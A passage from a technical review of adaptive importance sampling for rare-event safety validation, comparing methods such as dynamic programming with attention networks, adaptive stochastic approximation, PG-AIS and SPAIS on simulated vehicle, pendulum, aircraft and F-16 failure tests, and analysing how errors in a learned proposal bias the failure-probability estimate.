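The policy produced failures 21 times as often as plain simulation, but only 3.3 times as often as uniform sampling. It differs from uniform sampling mainly in how plausible its failures are. Uniform sampling finds crashes in which the other driver keeps changing speed, signal and direction at random. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the disturbances' ordinary probability, averaged over 100 failing runs. It appears to be a per-step average, because the logarithms of the seven probabilities average −5.27, almost exactly the uniform result. On that reading, a ten-step collision found by uniform sampling is typically about 10²⁰ times less probable than one found by the policy.

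The last column also tests whether the policy samples from f. Collisions in plain simulation are exact draws from f, so an accurate policy should produce collisions with the same average log-likelihood, provided the starting conditions are weighted by their probability of failure. The policy's collisions average 0.345 lower per step, which makes a typical ten-step collision about 30 times less probable, so the policy didn't reproduce the true mix of failures. Part of the difference may come from the starting conditions. If Corso and colleagues drew these at their ordinary rates, even an exact policy would produce too many collisions from safe starts, which take more unusual driving to cause.

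The failure rates do not reflect the computation needed to build the table. Two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, and simulating seven disturbances in each takes 5.67 million simulator steps, equivalent to about 354,000 runs of 2.9 seconds each. Plain simulation would estimate a failure probability of 0.008 to within 10% in about 12,400 runs, so it takes much less computation than the table when failures are this common. At one failure in 100,000 runs, plain simulation would need almost ten million runs, while the table would still take 5.67 million steps to build.

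### Four more cars and a learned average

Adding three more cars makes a complete table impossible, because five vehicles with 900 states each have about 590 trillion joint states. Corso and colleagues therefore split the scene into four pairs, each with the car under test and one other car. They computed a table vᵢ for each pair as if the remaining cars were absent. The four tables together have 3.24 million entries.

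The pairs leave out some interactions. In the normal five-car run, the car under test waits for all four others before turning. In a pair, it might turn as soon as the other car has passed, so a collision that is likely in the pair may be impossible in the full scene.

To correct for this, Corso and colleagues combined the tables with a neural network adapted from a method called *Attend, Adapt and Transfer*, which reuses solutions to old problems in a new one. The combined estimate is

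ṽ(s) = w₀(s) v_base(s) + w₁(s) v₁ + w₂(s) v₂ + w₃(s) v₃ + w₄(s) v₄

The attention weights w are positive, sum to one and change with the state, so the network can give the most weight to whichever car is most dangerous. The term v_base is the output of a second small network, which learns from scratch and can provide an estimate where none of the pairs gives a good one.

Both networks learn from runs of the full five-car simulation under the current policy. For each state a run visits, the training target is zero if the run ends safely. If it ends in a collision, the target is the product of p(x|s)/π(x|s) over the rest of the run. The expected value of these targets is v(s), and training reduces the squared difference between them and ṽ(s). As the estimates improve, the policy causes more collisions, which gives the networks more failures to learn from.

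The number of possible disturbance combinations also grows exponentially with the number of cars. With seven disturbances for each of four cars, there are 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations at every step, and computing the policy requires v for the state after each one. Corso and colleagues allowed only one car to act per step, which reduced the number to 4 × 7 = 28.

This restriction also changes the disturbance model. If the four cars acted independently, two or more would receive a disturbance in the same step about once in 300 steps. The restricted model rules this out, although a second car can still receive one 0.18 seconds later. The restriction may have a larger effect on how often any disturbance occurs. With independent cars, 9.3% of steps include a disturbance, compared with 2.4% if the simulator picks one car at random and then uses the seven probabilities above. Corso and colleagues don't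 give the probabilities of the 28 disturbances, so it isn't clear how much the restriction changes μ.

### Results with five cars

| Method | Sampled failure rate | Log-likelihood of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.0011 ± 0.0003 | −0.437 ± 0.069 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.033 ± 0.002 | −7.374 ± 0.079 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.0027 ± 0.0005 | −0.436 ± 0.041 |
| Dynamic programming and network | 0.222 ± 0.004 | −0.947 ± 0.145 |

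One of the failures shows a real weakness in the junction rule. The last car on the left signaled a turn but drove straight on, and the car under test pulled out in front of it.

Corso and colleagues write that each method's failure rate comes from 1,000 runs, but the margins of error in this table match about 10,000 runs. In their conclusion, they put the policy's gain over "importance sampling baselines" at one to two orders of magnitude. That is right for the cross-entropy method, which the policy beat by factors of 19 with two cars and 82 with five, but the policy produced only 3.3 and 6.7 times as many failures as uniform sampling.

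Comparing results per run also favours the policy, because it ignores the time the policy spends looking ahead to 28 possible next states at each step. If every look-ahead takes a full simulator step, plain simulation could complete 28 runs in the time the policy takes for one, which cuts the policy's advantage from about 200-fold to 7-fold. In the same computing time, uniform sampling would find about four times as many collisions as the policy, though far less plausible ones. Using a fast motion model to predict the next states would restore most of the policy's advantage.

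### Adding up four small risks

The network's design makes it hard to combine the risks from several cars. Suppose each of the four cars has an independent 0.001 chance of causing a collision. The chance of at least one collision is then 1 − 0.999⁴, or almost 0.004. But the network takes a weighted average of the four tables, with weights that add up to one, so the result can't exceed 0.001.

The network v_base has to supply the difference. If it has a weight of 0.1, for example, its output must be 0.031, so that 0.1 × 0.031 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.004. The network can represent this value, but missing it adds little to the squared error. An estimate of 0.001 when the true value is 0.004 adds 0.000009, whereas an estimate of 0.8 when the true value is 0.9 adds 0.01, about 1,100 times as much. Corso and colleagues don't report the weights that the network learned.

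The missing factor of four may not matter much for choosing disturbances, because it cancels when the tester rescales the probabilities. Suppose a disturbance raises one car's risk from 0.001 to 0.01. The true total rises from about 0.004 to 0.013, and the average, with a weight of one quarter on each table, rises from 0.001 to 0.00325. Both increase by a factor of 3.25.

The cancellation is only partial because the weights change with the state. If the same disturbance also moves all the attention to the dangerous car, the estimate rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01. The policy then favours this disturbance about three times too strongly compared with disturbances that don't change the weights. An estimate of μ read directly from the network has no such cancellation, so it would be wrong by the full factor of four.

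### Why most runs still ended safely

An exact policy would have caused a collision in every run that started where a collision was reachable. But five in six runs with two cars ended safely, as did almost four in five with five cars. Corso and colleagues don't explain the gap, but several features of their set-up could account for it.

With two cars, some starting conditions may be safe whatever the other driver does. If a collision was possible from only a sixth of them, the highest failure rate any policy could achieve would be 0.167.

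The grid is another likely cause. If its 15 speed values run evenly from zero to the drivers' preferred 29 m/s, they are about 2 m/s apart, while the strongest disturbance changes a car's speed by only 0.54 m/s in a step. As in the aircraft example, interpolation then blurs the effect of each disturbance. Interpolation can also give a positive v to states from which a collision is no longer possible, and a run that enters such a state can't end in a failure. The state may also be incomplete, since its four variables include the other car's intention to turn only if the lane number represents it.

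The five-car result is harder to attribute to the starting conditions, because Corso and colleagues mention a range of them only for two cars. If every five-car run began from the same arrangement, a collision was possible from that arrangement, since plain simulation found some, and an exact policy would have produced one every time. Errors in the tables and the network would then explain every run that ended safely. Counting the failures separately for each start would show how much of the gap comes from the policy in either scenario.

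Corso and colleagues also left estimating μ with the policy to future work, so the study's only estimates of μ are the Monte Carlo rates of 0.8% with two cars and 0.11% with five. Importance-weighted runs would have been a useful check, because at these rates plain simulation can estimate μ accurately enough for comparison. Getting within 10% takes about 12,400 plain runs with two cars and 91,000 with five.

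## Learning the policy from simulated runs

Filling in a grid of failure probabilities requires a simulator that can start in any state, and few enough states to list. Many simulators only run forward from a chosen start, so the tester has to learn the policy from the runs. The tester can estimate v from the runs and compute the policy from it, or fit the policy directly to the disturbances that occurred in failing runs.

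### Updating v after every step

Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja (2006), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation*, estimate v and improve the policy within the same simulation. Their method, adaptive stochastic approximation, keeps a table with one value per state and starts from any positive guesses. The policy q can start at the ordinary probabilities. Each time a disturbance x moves the run from s to s', the method changes the entry for s:

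v(s) ← (1−a) v(s) + a · [p(x|s)/q(x|s)] · v(s')

The step size a, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The value v(s') is 1 at a failure and 0 at a safe end state. The method then sets the probability of x to p(x|s)v(s')/v(s), the zero-variance formula, and rescales the probabilities in s to add up to one. A small floor, δ, keeps each probability above zero. Ahamed and colleagues adjust the transition probabilities between states directly, which is equivalent when the disturbance determines the next state.

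The update works because the average of [p(x|s)/q(x|s)]v(s') over draws from q is Σ p(x|s)v(s'), the right-hand side of the recursion for v. The table therefore moves toward the same values whichever policy generates the runs. Each weight covers only one step, so it varies far less than a product of weights over a whole run. Once the table and policy are exact, [p(x|s)/q(x|s)]v(s') equals v(s) for every disturbance the policy draws, so further updates have no sampling noise and leave the table unchanged.

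The method can also learn from safe runs, so the policy can start to move towards a collision before any run has ended in one. In the safety-margin example, suppose the guess is 0.1 for every margin, a = 0.5 and δ = 0.001. If the margin grows from 3 in the first run and the run ends safely, v(3) falls to 0.05 and the probability of growing drops to the floor. After rescaling, the policy shrinks the margin at 3 with probability 0.99. If the next run goes from 3 to 2 and back to 3, the probability of shrinking at margin 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.19.

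Ahamed and colleagues proved that the table converges to the true v with probability one if the number of states is finite, the runs can reach every state, and the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The policy then converges to the zero-variance policy with the floor applied, so a few runs still end safely. For a constant step size, they proved only that the error is of the order of a, which they concede is "of little value" for very small probabilities.

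In practice, constant steps did far better than that. One test had two queues in a row, each serving customers twelve times as fast as they arrived. The rare event was that the total number waiting reached a threshold before the queues emptied. At a threshold of 25, the true probability is 2.87 × 10⁻²⁵, and step sizes from 0.2 to 0.9 all gave that figure. At 0.1 the estimate was still too high after 300,000 steps, and at 0.98 it was usually too low, with occasional spikes.

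They also compared the method with two others that change the policy only after a batch of complete runs. Adaptive Monte Carlo estimates v for each state by averaging weighted runs that start there. The cross-entropy method fits the probabilities to the runs that reached the threshold. At a threshold of 12, which is reached with probability 1.47 × 10⁻¹¹, the one-step method took half a second starting from the ordinary probabilities. The other two had not converged after two hours. None of the cross-entropy method's runs reached the threshold. In adaptive Monte Carlo's first batch, almost every run emptied the queues, so the new policy made emptying impossible, and the first run of the next batch was still going after 8.9 billion steps.

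Adaptive Monte Carlo was faster than the one-step method at a threshold of 50 when it started from a better policy. At a threshold of 150, where the probability is 2.19 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹, adaptive Monte Carlo took 47 minutes and the one-step method took 10. The cross-entropy method estimated about half the true probability at 50, even after about 800 batches, and did not converge at 150.

Meester (2018), in *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations*, proved that adaptive algorithms converge at an exponential rate for most problems that have a zero-variance proposal of this kind. This result describes long-run behavior, but at a threshold of 12, adaptive Monte Carlo started from the ordinary probabilities and never finished its second batch.

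The main limit is the size of the table. With five queues and a threshold of 20, it had 42,505 entries, and the calculation took almost two hours. A threshold of 50 would have needed about 3.2 million entries, too many for the method as implemented.

### Accelerated Policy Evaluation

Xu and colleagues applied the one-step update to autonomous systems in 2021 and called the method Accelerated Policy Evaluation. The tester can set the disturbances and knows their ordinary probabilities, but doesn't need to know how the simulator turns a disturbance into the next state. The tester doesn't change the system under test.

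Accelerated Policy Evaluation was first tried with a table, in a small grid world where a trained agent walks to a goal while a block of lava moves around. The agent fails if it touches the lava or gets stuck, which happens in about 0.4% of runs. Each method ran until its estimate had stayed within 1% for 2,000 steps. Plain simulation took 19,306 runs on average and Accelerated Policy Evaluation took 552. Both gave estimates close to the true value, and those from the learned method varied about half as much. Its runs were longer, at 16 steps each compared with 4, so it needed about 35 times fewer runs but only about nine times fewer simulator steps.

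Xu and colleagues state that the policy converges to the zero-variance policy when states and actions are finite. Their update has the same floor δ as the earlier method, so the earlier theorem supports convergence only to the zero-variance policy with the floor applied.

For continuous states, the method replaces the table with a Gaussian process and the list of probabilities with a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes simple random numbers into a more complicated distribution. It also includes practical changes that the theorem doesn't cover. When a run fails, the method spreads credit for the failure over all the run's steps. It updates the policy only after failures, so safe runs no longer change it directly. When failures are very rare, training starts from a policy with a wider spread of disturbances than ordinary operation, because otherwise there would be too few failures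 to learn from.

The hardest test was an intersection where a car turns left at constant speed and another vehicle may hit it. The disturbance is the other vehicle's behaviour, and the probability of a crash in a plain simulation run, μ, is 1.70 × 10⁻⁶. After about 1,000 training runs, the policy made the other vehicle accelerate early and then drive normally, and 75% of sampled runs ended in a crash. Plain simulation would need about 1.76 million runs for a 95% chance of at least one crash.

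The estimate of μ was much less impressive. Over five training runs with different random seeds, it was too high by 1.08 × 10⁻⁶ on average, with a standard deviation of 2.88 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.7 times μ itself. The combined error, 3.07 × 10⁻⁶, is larger than the error from always estimating zero. Some of this error may come from how they measured it. In an easier version of the intersection, where μ is 0.063, they report a standard deviation of 0.066 for plain simulation, about what one would expect from only 14 simulated runs. The figures may therefore include estimates from early in training.

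Xu and colleagues took their estimate from the Gaussian process instead of averaging the weights of failing runs. A tester could check the estimate by freezing the learned policy and doing this averaging on new runs. If all failures had the same weight, a policy that fails 75% of the time would need only 34 runs for a relative error of 10%. Xu and colleagues don't report such a check, so it isn't clear whether the problem came from the policy or the Gaussian process.

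A high sampled failure rate is poor evidence that a method's estimates are accurate. The cross-entropy method produced crashes even more often at both intersections, yet its estimates of μ were close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had concentrated on some of the failure modes. In a third test, on a simulated lunar lander with μ = 0.0013, their own method produced failures over a hundred times as often as plain simulation did, but its estimates varied three times as much.

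### Fitting the policy to failures

The cross-entropy method never estimates v. It looks for the policy with the smallest divergence KL(f‖q) from the failure distribution. Written out, this is

KL(f‖q) = Σ f(τ) log f(τ) − Σ f(τ) log q(τ)

The policy affects only the last term. The logarithm of q(τ) is a sum over steps, and the simulator's own probabilities contribute the same amount to it under any policy. Training therefore maximizes the average of Σ log q(x|s) over failing runs, which means making the disturbances that occur in failures as probable as the policy can.

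With a table of discrete disturbances, the solution sets the new probability of x in state s to the number of times x occurred in s in failing runs, divided by the number of times failing runs visited s. Both counts weight each run by its importance weight. In the safety-margin example, 91% of the disturbances at margin 2 in failing runs shrink the margin, so the estimate is 0.91, the same value as the formula with v gives.

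Fitting the policy requires failed runs, and at first there are none. The cross-entropy method therefore simulates a batch of runs, ranks them by how close they came to failure, and treats the top tenth, say, as failures. It fits the policy to those runs and simulates another batch, in which the top tenth come closer to failure. The threshold for treating a run as a failure rises in this way until it reaches the real definition of failure.

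This can be fast, as an example with a single random number shows. Suppose x follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails if x exceeds 4, which happens once in about 31,600 draws. The top tenth of ordinary draws lie above 1.28 and average 1.76, so the method moves the centre of its proposal to 1.76. The next threshold is 3.04, and the centre moves to 3.32, the weighted average of the draws above that threshold. A tenth of the draws from the new proposal would exceed 4.60, so the threshold is capped at 4, the failure level. The third fit moves the centre to 4.23, and 59% of draws from the resulting proposal are failures.

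These figures assume large batches. In a small batch, the top tenth of runs may come mostly from one failure mode. The proposal then shifts toward that mode, and later batches contain even fewer runs of the other mode.

### A policy gradient for rare events

In the work on reinforcement learning that derived the sample-size requirement for plain simulation, Corso and colleagues extended the cross-entropy method to policies that a neural network computes from the state. The network has adjustable parameters θ, and training changes them a little at a time in the direction that reduces the divergence. With N runs sampled from the current policy, that direction is

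(1/N) Σ 1{τᵢ fails} w(τᵢ) Σ ∇ log q(x|s)

where the inner sum covers the steps of run i and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. They call the method policy gradient adaptive importance sampling, or PG-AIS.

Ordinary policy-gradient learning uses the same formula, with a reward in place of 1{fails}w(τ). If the reward were 1 for every failure, the policy could get the highest score by repeating a single failure. The importance weight p/q prevents this on average, because it shrinks as the policy makes a run more common. The updates keep adjusting the frequency of each kind of failure until it matches that kind's share of f, as long as that kind still appears in the samples.

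A variant called VB-AIS learns Q(s,x), the probability of failure after disturbance x in state s, through one-step updates like those of Ahamed and colleagues. If the disturbances are discrete, the policy is p(x|s)Q(s,x)/v(s). If they are continuous, a second network learns a normal distribution that approximates this formula as closely as possible.

Corso and colleagues tested both methods on the pendulum, in runs of 20 steps of 0.05 seconds. In one version, the random torque takes one of five values and the probability of a fall, μ, is 2.53 × 10⁻⁵. In the other, the torque follows a normal distribution and μ is 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. Each method had 50,000 runs, including those for training, and every experiment was repeated ten times. The cross-entropy baseline used the same distribution of torques in every state. The table gives the average absolute error as a fraction of μ.

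| Method and number of proposals | Five torque values | Continuous torque |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 99% | 103% |
| Cross-entropy, one | 51% | 52% |
| Cross-entropy, two | 62% | 25% |
| PG-AIS, one | 22% | 51% |
| PG-AIS, two | 18% | 10% |
| PG-AIS, four | 11% | 14% |
| VB-AIS, one | 43% | 56% |
| VB-AIS, two | 35% | 30% |

With continuous torques and one proposal, PG-AIS underestimated μ by 51% on average. The policy was a bell curve over torque at each state, and it tended to find falls on one side only. The ten results had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed the error. With five torque values, the policy can give high probability to strong pushes in both directions, and one proposal did much better.

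Adding a second proposal cut the error to 10%. The method draws a share of the runs from each policy and calculates every weight against the average of their probabilities:

w(τ) = p(τ) / [(q₁(τ) + q₂(τ))/2]

The method then assigns each run to the policy most likely to have produced it and trains each policy only on its own runs. One policy came to produce mostly falls to the left and the other mostly falls to the right. The tester has to guess the number of policies in advance, and in this case four did slightly worse than two.

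VB-AIS gained less from extra proposals. Both of its policies tried to cover both falls, which Corso and colleagues attribute to the policies learning from a shared store of past runs. For PG-AIS, subtracting a baseline, a learned estimate of the chance of failure meant to reduce noise, raised the error from 51% to 99% with one continuous proposal and from 10% to 93% with two. They suggest that a neural network has trouble representing such small probabilities, which are all below the failure rate. Starting the policy close to the disturbance model helped in most cases.

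### SPAIS, step by step

In December 2024, Delecki and colleagues introduced State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling (SPAIS), the method used in the pendulum example near the start. SPAIS also minimises KL(f‖q), but changes how the policy learns from a batch of runs. In PG-AIS, each run counts in proportion to its weight. While the policy is still far from f, one run with a huge weight can determine the whole update. SPAIS keeps a set of N runs that should come to resemble draws from f, and counts each run equally.

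The policy is a normal distribution over disturbances. Two small neural networks compute its mean and its covariances from the current state, and they begin by imitating the disturbance model. The method simulates N runs to fill the set and then repeats four steps:

1. It simulates N new runs under the current policy and stores each run's weight, p(τ)/q(τ), for the final estimate.
2. It scores each new run with the weight times a smoothed version of the failure indicator.
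3. It compares each new run with one run in the set. A new run with the higher score always replaces the old one. Otherwise it does so with a probability equal to the ratio of the two scores, so a run with a third of the old score gets in one time in three.
4. It trains the networks to make the disturbances in the updated set more probable.

The third step applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into approximate draws from another. A run with a large weight is unlikely to be replaced, so it stays in the set and influences training over many rounds instead of through one large update.

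The smoothing is there because the rule can't rank safe runs. Under the exact indicator they all score zero, and almost every early run is safe. Delecki and colleagues replace the indicator with

1 / (1 + exp(−(c(τ) − γ)/β))

where c(τ) measures how close the run came to failure, γ is the value at which it fails, and β is 0.01. The pendulum fails at 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians. If c is the largest angle in radians, a run that falls 0.05 short gets 0.0067 and one that falls 0.1 short gets 0.000045. Runs near the limit therefore displace runs that stay upright, and real failures displace both.

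Neither the smoothing nor the replacement rule biases the final estimate, because the estimate uses all the simulated runs, the exact definition of failure, and each run's weight under the policy that produced it. Both do, however, affect which policy the method learns. The published algorithm keeps each old run's score from the round in which the run entered the set, even though the policy has changed since then, so the algorithm follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule only approximately.

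### Four tests against the baselines

Delecki and colleagues tested SPAIS on the pendulum and three larger problems.

| Test | μ | State variables | Disturbances per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 5 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 | 1 | 40 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 6 | 200 |

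At the crosswalk, the disturbances are the pedestrian's accelerations and errors in the car's perception of the pedestrian's position and speed. In the aircraft test, the disturbances change an intruding plane's vertical speed while a collision avoidance system advises the other plane's pilot. The F-16 starts at 578 feet, rolled to one side and pointing 27 degrees down. Its autopilot has to level the wings and pull up, using noisy readings of orientation and rotation.

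Each method again had 50,000 runs and ten trials. The table gives the average size of the error as a share of μ.

| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| PG-AIS | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| SPAIS | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

SPAIS had the smallest error in every test, and its average bias was at most 6%. Plain simulation is easy to beat at this budget because failures are so rare. In 50,000 ordinary runs, the expected number is about one for the pendulum, one for the aircraft and three for each of the other two, and 37% of such pendulum trials would have none. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, matching SPAIS's accuracy would take about 9 million ordinary runs for the pendulum and between 0.9 and 1.3 million for the others. SPAIS therefore needed about 180 times fewer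 runs on the pendulum and around 20 times fewer elsewhere, including its training runs.

SPAIS may be more accurate on the pendulum than its measured error suggests. Delecki and colleagues took the true values from ten million ordinary runs, which would contain about 196 pendulum failures. That leaves the reference value uncertain by about 7%, more than the error they measured. On the aircraft problem, SPAIS has a modest advantage over the cross-entropy method, with an error of 18% compared with 26%. Their conclusion claims at least two times lower variance than the baselines, but they use absolute error as the measure of variance, and these two errors differ by less than a factor of two. Part of the 18% error may come from the intruder's random starting position, which SPAIS doesn't tilt.

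The comparison with PG-AIS on the pendulum is also unclear because Delecki and colleagues don't say how many proposals PG-AIS used. Its error of 47% is close to the 51% that Corso and colleagues found with one proposal and far from the 10% they found with two. With two, PG-AIS would have come close to SPAIS on this problem. A missing second proposal is unlikely to explain the aircraft result, where PG-AIS underestimated μ by 91%. The intruder can approach from above or below, and if the two are about equally likely, missing one would lower the estimate by only about half.

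SPAIS also used a single normal distribution, so that choice doesn't explain why PG-AIS kept to one side of the pendulum. If its network was flexible enough, PG-AIS could have represented the rule of pushing the pendulum the way it leans, but it didn't learn that rule in training.

The learned policies also show how the systems fail. At the crosswalk, SPAIS moved the pedestrian into the road and then slowed them down, which kept them in front of the car for longer. With the F-16, it increased the error in the roll reading just before the pull-up, so the autopilot started the manoeuvre late. The cross-entropy policy, which can't respond to the state, applied disturbances to the F-16 that averaged close to zero, and had to rely on their wide spread. On the aircraft problem, it sampled intruders from below more often, whereas SPAIS sampled them evenly from above and below.

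### Proposals since 2024

Several later papers improve the proposal in other ways. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts several proposals at once to cover separate failure regions. In a two-dimensional example, three proposals covered all three regions after 12 rounds. The two methods it was compared with gave biased estimates, and the bias tended to grow as failures became rarer or the number of samples fell. The pendulum example had the same problem in a more complex setting, and using more proposals helped there too.

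*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) uses mixtures of distributions that each vary mainly in a few directions, which keeps the number of parameters manageable. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) trains a normalizing flow and searches among the simple random numbers it takes as input. One of its three simulated robotics tests is the F-16 system, with noise in the aircraft's starting state instead of its sensors. The certification method of Dietrich and colleagues (2026) also changes only how runs start. None of the four methods adjusts the disturbance probabilities to the state during a run, so they don't replace SPAIS for long runs in which the right disturbance depends on what has happened so far.

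### What each method needs

All the learning methods require that the disturbance can be set at every step, that its ordinary probability is known, and that the state can be read. None requires restarting the simulator in arbitrary states. The methods differ in which disturbances they handle and how they find the first failures.

| Method | Disturbances | Measure of closeness to failure | Steps per run in tests |
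|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stochastic approximation | Discrete, with a finite table of states | None | No fixed length |
| Accelerated Policy Evaluation | Discrete or continuous | None, but may need a wide starting policy | About 3 at the rare-crash intersection |
| PG-AIS | Discrete or continuous | Ranking of runs | 20, and up to 200 with large errors |
| VB-AIS | Discrete or continuous | Ranking of runs | 20 |
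| SPAIS | Continuous | Numerical value | 20 to 200 |

Closeness to failure is easy to measure for a collision, where the smallest gap during the run is enough, but harder to measure for a failure that gives no warning. If a planner crashes because one exact combination of readings triggers a software fault, there are no near misses, so a method that gradually raises its threshold has no intermediate runs to learn from. The one-step methods don't need a measure of closeness, but in continuous problems they still have to encounter some failures before they can learn.

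PG-AIS uses only the ranking of the runs by gap, so a tester could measure the gap in feet or metres, or take its logarithm, and get the same result. SPAIS compares the gap with β, so changing the units changes how strictly it favours near failures. Delecki and colleagues found that any β between 0.0001 and 0.01 worked well on their problems, but a tester with a different measure would have to check that range again.

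For a small model with discrete states, the one-step table is the best supported choice, because it has a convergence proof and has estimated probabilities far lower than any in the vehicle tests. For a simulator with continuous disturbances and runs of a hundred steps or more, SPAIS has the best results so far, although they come from only four problems and from the group that developed it. The rarest failure in those problems occurred about once in 51,000 runs, so Delecki and colleagues could check the answer by brute force, which would be impractical for a failure that occurs once in a billion runs.

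The commercial truck's highway test has 200 steps and two position errors per step, so it is no larger than the F-16 problem by either measure. At 47 seconds per run, the 50,000 runs that SPAIS used would take 27 days on one machine and cost about $780. Access to the state is the harder requirement, because the F-16 simulator exposes all 13 variables, while a commercial planner may not expose its estimates and plans.

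## How errors in the policy distort the estimate

A tester who calculates or learns the failure probabilities ends up with an approximation, ṽ(s), instead of the true v(s). Suppose, as before, that the state and the disturbance determine the next state, and that ṽ is 1 at a failure and 0 at a safe end state. One step of the recursion applied to ṽ gives

Tṽ(s) = Σ p(x|s) ṽ(s')

If ṽ were exact, Tṽ(s) would equal ṽ(s). In general it doesn't, so the tester divides by Tṽ(s) to make the policy's probabilities add up to one:

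q(x|s) = p(x|s) ṽ(s') / Tṽ(s)

A step from s to s' then has the weight p/q = Tṽ(s)/ṽ(s'). A run that passes through s₁ to sₙ and fails at sₙ₊₁ has the product of these weights:

[Tṽ(s₁)/ṽ(s₂)] · [Tṽ(s₂)/ṽ(s₃)] · … · [Tṽ(sₙ)/ṽ(sₙ₊₁)]

The last denominator is 1. Shifting each of the others one bracket to the right, and multiplying and dividing by ṽ(s₁), gives

w(τ) = ṽ(s₁) · [Tṽ(s₁)/ṽ(s₁)] · [Tṽ(s₂)/ṽ(s₂)] · … · [Tṽ(sₙ)/ṽ(sₙ)]

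Each ratio measures how far ṽ departs from the recursion in one state. In the safety-margin example, the direct-path guesses of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 have a ratio of 1 at margin 3. Their ratio is 1.09 at margins 2 and 1 because they leave out the detours. The direct path to a collision visits each margin once and has a weight of 0.001 × 1.09² = 0.00119. A path that returns once from margin 1 to margin 2 before the collision visits both margins twice, so its weight is 0.001 × 1.09⁴ = 0.00141.

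### Small errors over many steps

If the ratios lie between 0.95 and 1.05, the weight of a 100-step run can range from 0.006 to 131 times ṽ(s₁). Errors that are independent across steps mostly cancel. If each ratio is 0.95 or 1.05 with equal probability, the relative variance of the weight is 1.0025¹⁰⁰ − 1, or 0.28, and 28 runs give a relative error of 10%.

A coarse grid or a neural network tends to make similar errors in neighbouring states, so the errors on the way to one kind of failure are often all in the same direction. In the invented truck example, 90% of collisions are drift and 10% are sudden error, with μ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose every run under the policy ends in a collision after 100 steps, and the ratio at every step is 1.05 on the way to a drift and 0.95 on the way to a sudden error. A drift then has 22,000 times the weight of a sudden error, so the policy produces drifts 22,000 times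 too rarely relative to sudden errors. Drifts make up one run in 2,500 instead of nine in ten.

A test of 1,000 runs gives one of these results:

| Drifts in the sample | Chance | Estimate of μ | Standard error from the sample | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1,000 |
| One | 27% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 |
| Two or more | 6% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ or more | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ or more | about 2 or more |

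The estimate is correct on average, but no single test can come close to the true value of 10⁻⁵. In two out of three tests, the estimate is a tenth of the true value and its standard error is zero. The tester computes the standard error from the same runs as the estimate, so neither accounts for a failure mode that doesn't occur in those runs. The true standard error for 1,000 runs is 141% of μ, and reducing it to 10% would take about 200,000 runs.

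The sampled failure rate is 100% in all three rows. That rate measures how much of the policy's own probability falls on failures, but a good estimate needs enough of that probability on every kind of failure that matters.

Overestimates are less of a danger than underestimates. An importance sampling estimate is never negative and its average is at most μ, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it exceeds 20μ is at most 5%. Whatever the proposal, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that μ is at least a twentieth of the estimate, but the weights alone provide no matching upper limit.

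### Failures the policy cannot reach

Suppose ṽ is exact on the right side of the two-barrier lane and 0 on the left. The policy then always pushes right first, and every run hits the right barrier with a weight of 0.5 × 1/820 = 1/1,640. The tester sees a collision in every run and identical weights, just as with the zero-variance policy, but the estimate is half of μ.

In general, the estimate converges to μ minus the probability of all failures that pass through a state where ṽ is wrongly zero. Checking the ratios along the simulated runs doesn't reveal the error, because here they all equal 1. The recursion fails only at margin 1 on the left, where Tṽ is 0.1 and ṽ is 0, and no run reaches that state.

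False zeros arise easily. Dynamic programming that starts from zero leaves some if it stops too early, as it did at margin 3 after two sweeps. Rounding a tiny probability down to zero also creates them.

### Fixed tilts and the second way to fail

Even a proposal that covers every failure can give an estimate with a very large variance. Glasserman and Wang showed that when the standard theory is used to choose a tilt, the estimate's variance can shrink more slowly than under plain simulation as the event becomes rarer. The earlier example with 400 independent sensor errors shows how. The system fails if the average error reaches 0.25, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The standard tilt raises the mean of every error to 0.25. Half of the runs then fail, and about 570 runs give a relative error of 10%.

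Suppose the system also fails if the average error falls to −0.5. This failure has probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, so it adds almost nothing to the risk. But under the upward tilt, a run that fails this way has a weight of at least 10²⁷, which raises the variance of the estimate to 7 × 10¹⁰ times that of plain simulation.

No tester would notice this, because the tilt produces such a run with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵¹, and the estimates are as good as before. If the lower limit is −0.25, the variance is again enormous, but the estimate misses half of the failures. The variance alone therefore doesn't distinguish the harmless case from the serious one. Choi and Glynn (2025) point out in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* that most work on importance sampling judges a proposal by its relative variance. They study how estimates behave when the proposal is not optimal.

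### A condition that limits every weight

One test for ṽ, based on the formula for the weight, is whether Tṽ(s) ≤ ṽ(s) in every state. If so, no ratio in the formula exceeds 1, and no run's weight exceeds ṽ(s₁). Since the average weight is μ, the average squared weight is at most ṽ(s₁)μ. If ṽ(s₁) is C times μ, the relative variance of a single run is therefore at most C − 1.

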